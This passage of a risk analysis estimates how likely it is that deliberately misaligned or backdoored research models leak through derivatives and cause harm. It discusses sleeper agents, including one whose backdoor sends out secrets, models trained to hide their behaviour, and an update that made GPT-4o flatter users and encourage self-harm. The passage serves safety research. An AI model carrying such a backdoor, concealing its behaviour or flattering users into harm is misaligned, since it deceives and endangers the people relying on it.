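Take one published organism. Let $D$ mean that someone outside the project makes a derivative of it, $B$ that the planted behaviour survives in the derivative, and $L$ that the warning is lost. Let $U$ mean that someone deploys the derivative without knowing what it is, and $H$ that harm follows. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(D)\,P(B\mid D)\,P(L\mid D,B)\,P(U\mid D,B,L)\,P(H\mid D,B,L,U)$$

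Each factor assumes that all the earlier conditions hold, so multiplying averages from separate studies can mislead. For example, merged language models often become more popular than their parents, but an even merge with a harmless partner removes nearly all of an organism's broad misalignment. The derivatives people are most likely to use may therefore keep the least of the behaviour. If a host lists the organism itself, the first two factors are close to 1.

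The evidence on the first factor, whether anyone makes a derivative, is indirect. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) surveyed models whose refusals someone had deliberately removed, and found that volunteers had repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, mostly as quantized copies. One producer's 192 models account for about 1,800 of these copies, and the other originals average just under two each. Some volunteers convert models on request, so an obscure organism would probably get fewer copies than a popular model.

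Researchers have measured the survival of planted behaviours much better than any other factor, but only in experiments. Quantization usually preserves a planted behaviour, an equal-weight merge usually removes it, and the results of fine-tuning vary widely. Nobody has tested a sample of the derivatives that people actually make from model organisms.

The evidence on the loss of the warning is again indirect. Of the eleven research models on Featherless compared earlier, six had a clear warning or research purpose in the host's description. Featherless also describes a twelfth, *qwen2.5-7b-sleeper-merged*, as having backdoors for safety research, which brings the count to seven of twelve. But the names of these models give some hint of their origin. A derivative with a neutral name would be harder to find and more likely to have lost its warning.

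No one has measured how often people unknowingly deploy leaked research models. Download counts can't provide this figure, as Sokhansanj (2025) explains in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, and someone who starts a fresh cloud machine may download the same model again. The counts also leave out people who use a model through a hosting service. Statistics can miss deleted models too, since *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers only models that were still public when the team collected its data. Hosting services could fill part of this gap by publishing the number of requests for each model, which they could do without storing prompts.

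Evidence on the last factor, harm, is missing too. PoisonGPT, Garrulus and the sleeper agents on Featherless have no confirmed victims. But checking these cases is not a systematic search of news archives or the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, so it can't show that no leaked organism has ever hurt anyone.

Even a thorough search could easily miss a real case. In the invented letting-agency example, a tenant injured by the rewired fuse would complain about the agency's advice. To report a leaked organism, someone would have to find out which model wrote the advice and then trace that model back through a GGUF file and a merge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of tracking real-world use and impact among the main obstacles to managing open models.

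### Two illustrative calculations

The percentages below are guesses, chosen to show how the uncertainty adds up. They are not estimates from data.

| Condition | Evidence | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a derivative | Indirect | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| The behaviour survives | Measured in experiments | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| The warning is lost | Indirect | 30% | 90% | 3 |
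| Someone deploys it unknowingly | None | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |
| Harm follows | None | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| All five | | 0.0000015% | 0.81% | 540,000 |

The guesses for the chance of harm depend mainly on how much people use the model. If one answer in 10,000 leads to harm, a deployment that produces 100 answers has about a 1% chance of causing harm, and one that produces 2,200 has about a 20% chance. If a model with a randomly triggered backdoor leaked by accident, the chance would be close to zero however many answers it gave.

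If researchers have published 1,000 model organisms, the expected number that ever cause harm is 0.000015 under the low guesses and about eight under the high ones.

Deployment accounts for more of this gap than any other factor. If the deployment rate were known to be exactly 1%, the high result would be 5,400 times the low one instead of 540,000 times. Knowing the exact survival rate would only reduce the ratio to 60,000. The table's range for deployment is so wide because no evidence narrows it. Most published research concerns survival, so more of that research would do little to settle how large the risk is.

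### Why the addition is probably small

Few people download deliberately misaligned research models. On the emergent misalignment project's Hugging Face page, three of the ten most recently updated models showed what appeared to be recent download counts, the highest of which was 6. The card for *Sleeper-Agent*, the 2023 model that responds to "mango pudding", showed 7 downloads in a month. EleutherAI's replication had 124, and cds-jb's adapter had 138. By comparison, Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million downloads a month for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

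Most models on the hub get little attention. For *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected data on 2.67 million public repositories in February 2026. Of the 967,002 that were at least six months old and at least 300 megabytes, only 66,909 (7%) had two or more likes.

A model organism with few downloads can have derivatives with many, because the hub counts each repository separately. One person can download the organism once and use it in a merge that thousands of people later use. But most organisms don't seem to have a popular merge, and their download counts are low enough that many of the downloaders are probably researchers.

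Model organisms also tend to start from small base models, often with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. This limits a misaligned model's ability to cause harm by itself, for example by breaking into a computer system. It does less to limit the harm from bad advice, since even a small model can tell someone to take belladonna or bridge a fuse with wire.

Many organisms also misbehave so openly that a user would soon stop using them. According to Turner and colleagues, the original insecure-code model made from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. A firm that tried this model would probably reject it within an hour. But the team set out to make more coherent organisms, which are better for research and also more convincing as assistants. Fewer than 1% of the answers from its own 32-billion-parameter organisms were incoherent, while 18% to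 39% were misaligned.

Specialists can often detect even hidden behaviours. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) write that earlier work found such behaviours easy to identify with interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal activity. They add that the usual ways of training model organisms may make this unrealistically easy. The office manager of a letting agency does not use these methods, so he may still miss a behaviour that is obvious to researchers.

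### Models made harmful on purpose

Anyone who wants a harmful model already has plenty to choose from. In the 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said that searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated" returned about 7,000 models. That same year, Sokhansanj used a longer list of search terms, including "jailbreak" and "roleplay", and collected 8,608 repositories. 10a Labs counted 12,360 repositories through early March 2026: 3,471 original models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets.

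These counts measure different things, so they don't give a growth rate. 10a Labs also sorted its search results with a single pass by a language model, without checking a sample by hand. But all three counts are in the thousands, whereas the three largest collections of organisms mentioned here contain 144 models in total: 56 in AuditBench, 38 in the emergent misalignment project and 50 in a collection that includes *spillover bad car advice*.

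Uncensored models are also more useful to criminals than a model organism trained to give bad medical advice, because that organism would give its own user bad answers. Sokhansanj tested 20 uncensored models on unsafe requests, such as ones for election disinformation or instructions for crimes, and they complied 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports that cybercriminals increasingly run malicious services on uncensored models.

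Taking every organism off the hub would probably do little to reduce deliberate misuse, because people who want harmful models would use uncensored ones instead. This counterfactual argument doesn't work for accidental leaks, where nobody wanted a harmful model. Someone who asks an uncensored model how to reset a fuse will normally get an honest answer, since removing refusals doesn't by itself make a model malicious. An organism trained on reckless repair advice could give a dangerous answer to the same question. If that organism had not existed, its unwitting user would most likely have chosen an ordinary model and come to no harm.

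The labels differ as well. All three surveys found uncensored models by searching for words such as "uncensored" in names, tags or descriptions, so most of the models they counted are openly labeled. The counts don't measure how many harmful models have lost their labels.

### Models misaligned by accident

Accidental leaks are better compared with ordinary fine-tunes that became misaligned unintentionally. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which even harmless fine-tuning made fairly safe models behave harmfully. Large developers make such mistakes too. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm. Outside testers discovered this only after release. OpenAI could go back to the previous version, unlike a hobbyist who has released open weights.

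Nobody knows how many accidentally misaligned models are on the hub, but even if they were very rare, they would outnumber the model organisms in the three collections. If 1 in 6,700 of the 967,002 older and larger repositories in Wu and colleagues' data contained such a model, there would be 144. The true rate could be higher or lower, and not all of these repositories contain language models.

An accidentally misaligned model is also more likely to meet all the conditions in the chain. It comes without a warning, because its maker doesn't know about the fault, and it was usually published for people to use. Most model organisms come with some warning and are meant for researchers.

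Strong misalignment may rarely arise by chance. One user thanked Turner, Soligo and colleagues for their models because the "misaligned" ones that amateurs had put on Hugging Face didn't seem to work. If people often fail to produce misalignment on purpose, ordinary fine-tuning may seldom produce as much of it as a good model organism has. But this is one person's impression, and a much weaker fault could still do more total harm in a model with many more users. Accidental misalignment is probably the larger problem, although no direct measurement supports this.

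### Why the risk may grow

Researchers are publishing more model organisms, and making one now takes less effort. The training script on cds-jb's model card lets the user choose a subject and either the broad or the narrow variant. Releases of uncensored models suggest how much such tools can increase supply. According to 10a Labs, producers released about 89 original uncensored models a month until a program called Heretic reduced the work to one command in November 2025. Over the next four and a half months, they released about 338 a month.

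More organisms would add risk only if people used them. An organism in a collection of 50 may get very little attention, and the one that gives bad car advice had 34 downloads in a month. The risk should therefore grow more slowly than the number of organisms, unless some of the new ones are attractive for other reasons.

Open base models are also improving. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best ones are 6 to 12 months behind the leading closed models. Turner and colleagues found a weak tendency for larger model organisms to be both more misaligned and more coherent, so organisms built on stronger bases may give worse advice and express it more coherently. But an organism does not improve after publication, and a newer official release soon outperforms it. Users then have little reason to choose the organism unless it has an unusual style or speciality.

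Some researchers now train model organisms to conceal their behaviour, as in AuditBench. A brief test is less likely to expose such a model, so someone is more likely to deploy it if it leaks. The damage would depend on what the model conceals, since needless flattery would do little harm to most firms but password theft could ruin them.

Hosts that list models automatically make unusual ones easier to reach. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many hosts, and concluded that cloud hosting of such models was rare. But Featherless' *Best uncensored AI models 2026* reports 781 in that company's catalogue. The figure comes from a marketing page, though it is plausible for a host that adds models based on download count and file format.

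Organisms can enter that catalogue in the same way, but it requires full weights, which excludes most of the emergent misalignment project's models because they are adapters. The maker of qwen2.5-7b-sleeper-merged appears to have met the requirement by merging an adapter into its base model. Most of the listed organisms are idle most of the time, so while automatic listing has clearly increased access to them, it is much less clear that it has increased their use.

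Using models as agents may increase the risk most, because a bad output is then more likely to cause harm. The office manager could read the draft about the fuse and decide not to send it, but an agent might run a harmful command before anyone sees it. TNG's sleeper agent showed that a backdoor can exploit this to send out secrets.

Application developers favour certain models, however. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend uncensored models. Of these, 30% run on models from the Dolphin family. The documentation for 43% of the applications mentions Ollama, while only 14% mentions downloading from Hugging Face, so developers seem to prefer models that are easy to install. An obscure organism is unlikely to become one of these favourites, but a popular derivative of it might. For now, agents will probably increase the harm from each leak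 more than the number of leaks.

### What researchers have said and done

When Turner, Soligo and colleagues announced their model organisms, a reader objected that they had put the harmful training data online as plain text. The reader thought harm was unlikely but asked why they should risk automated scrapers collecting it. Future models might be trained on the scraped text and learn the bad behaviour. Someone from the project agreed that harm was unlikely, but wrote that "the risk is there" and that it was easy to fix. The team compressed the files and later password-protected them.

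The password is in the project's setup instructions, so it stops simple scrapers but not people. *We built a tool to protect your dataset from simple scrapers* describes a tool that makes this kind of protection easier, but warns that it will not stop sophisticated scrapers. These can pass its test for human visitors at very little cost and can strip out canary strings, the marker texts that help developers find and exclude a dataset before training.

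These precautions protect the data but leave the model weights open, and someone who wants a chatbot is far more likely to download a model than a training set. The reply that harm was unlikely also concerned the datasets, and did not assess what would happen if somebody merged or deployed the models.

Other researchers reduce the danger by choosing harmless behaviours. The models in *mo-degrad organisms* have backdoors whose effects the card calls "deliberately harmless toys", such as answering in Spanish or in archaic English. If one of them leaked, a firm using it would have a puzzling fault, but its customers probably wouldn't be harmed. This precaution survives fine-tuning, merging and quantization because it doesn't depend on anyone reading a card. It suits research on how long backdoors last, where almost any recognisable behaviour will do, but is less suitable for studying emergent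 misalignment, which requires a broadly misaligned model.

A developer can also avoid publishing the harmful version. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions before releasing it. OpenAI concluded that the model was no more dangerous than others already available and released the ordinary version. Other people have since made hundreds of abliterated versions, so keeping the test model private did little to limit the supply of harmful ones. If a university group kept a model organism private, others would also be unable to check its results, and allowing those checks is the main reason to publish.

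One compromise would be to share organisms on request. Another would be to ask the volunteers who repackage models to copy warnings automatically. 10a Labs found that three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies of uncensored models, and mradermacher alone made 36%. If organisms follow the same pattern, changing a few conversion programs could preserve many of the warnings that now disappear.
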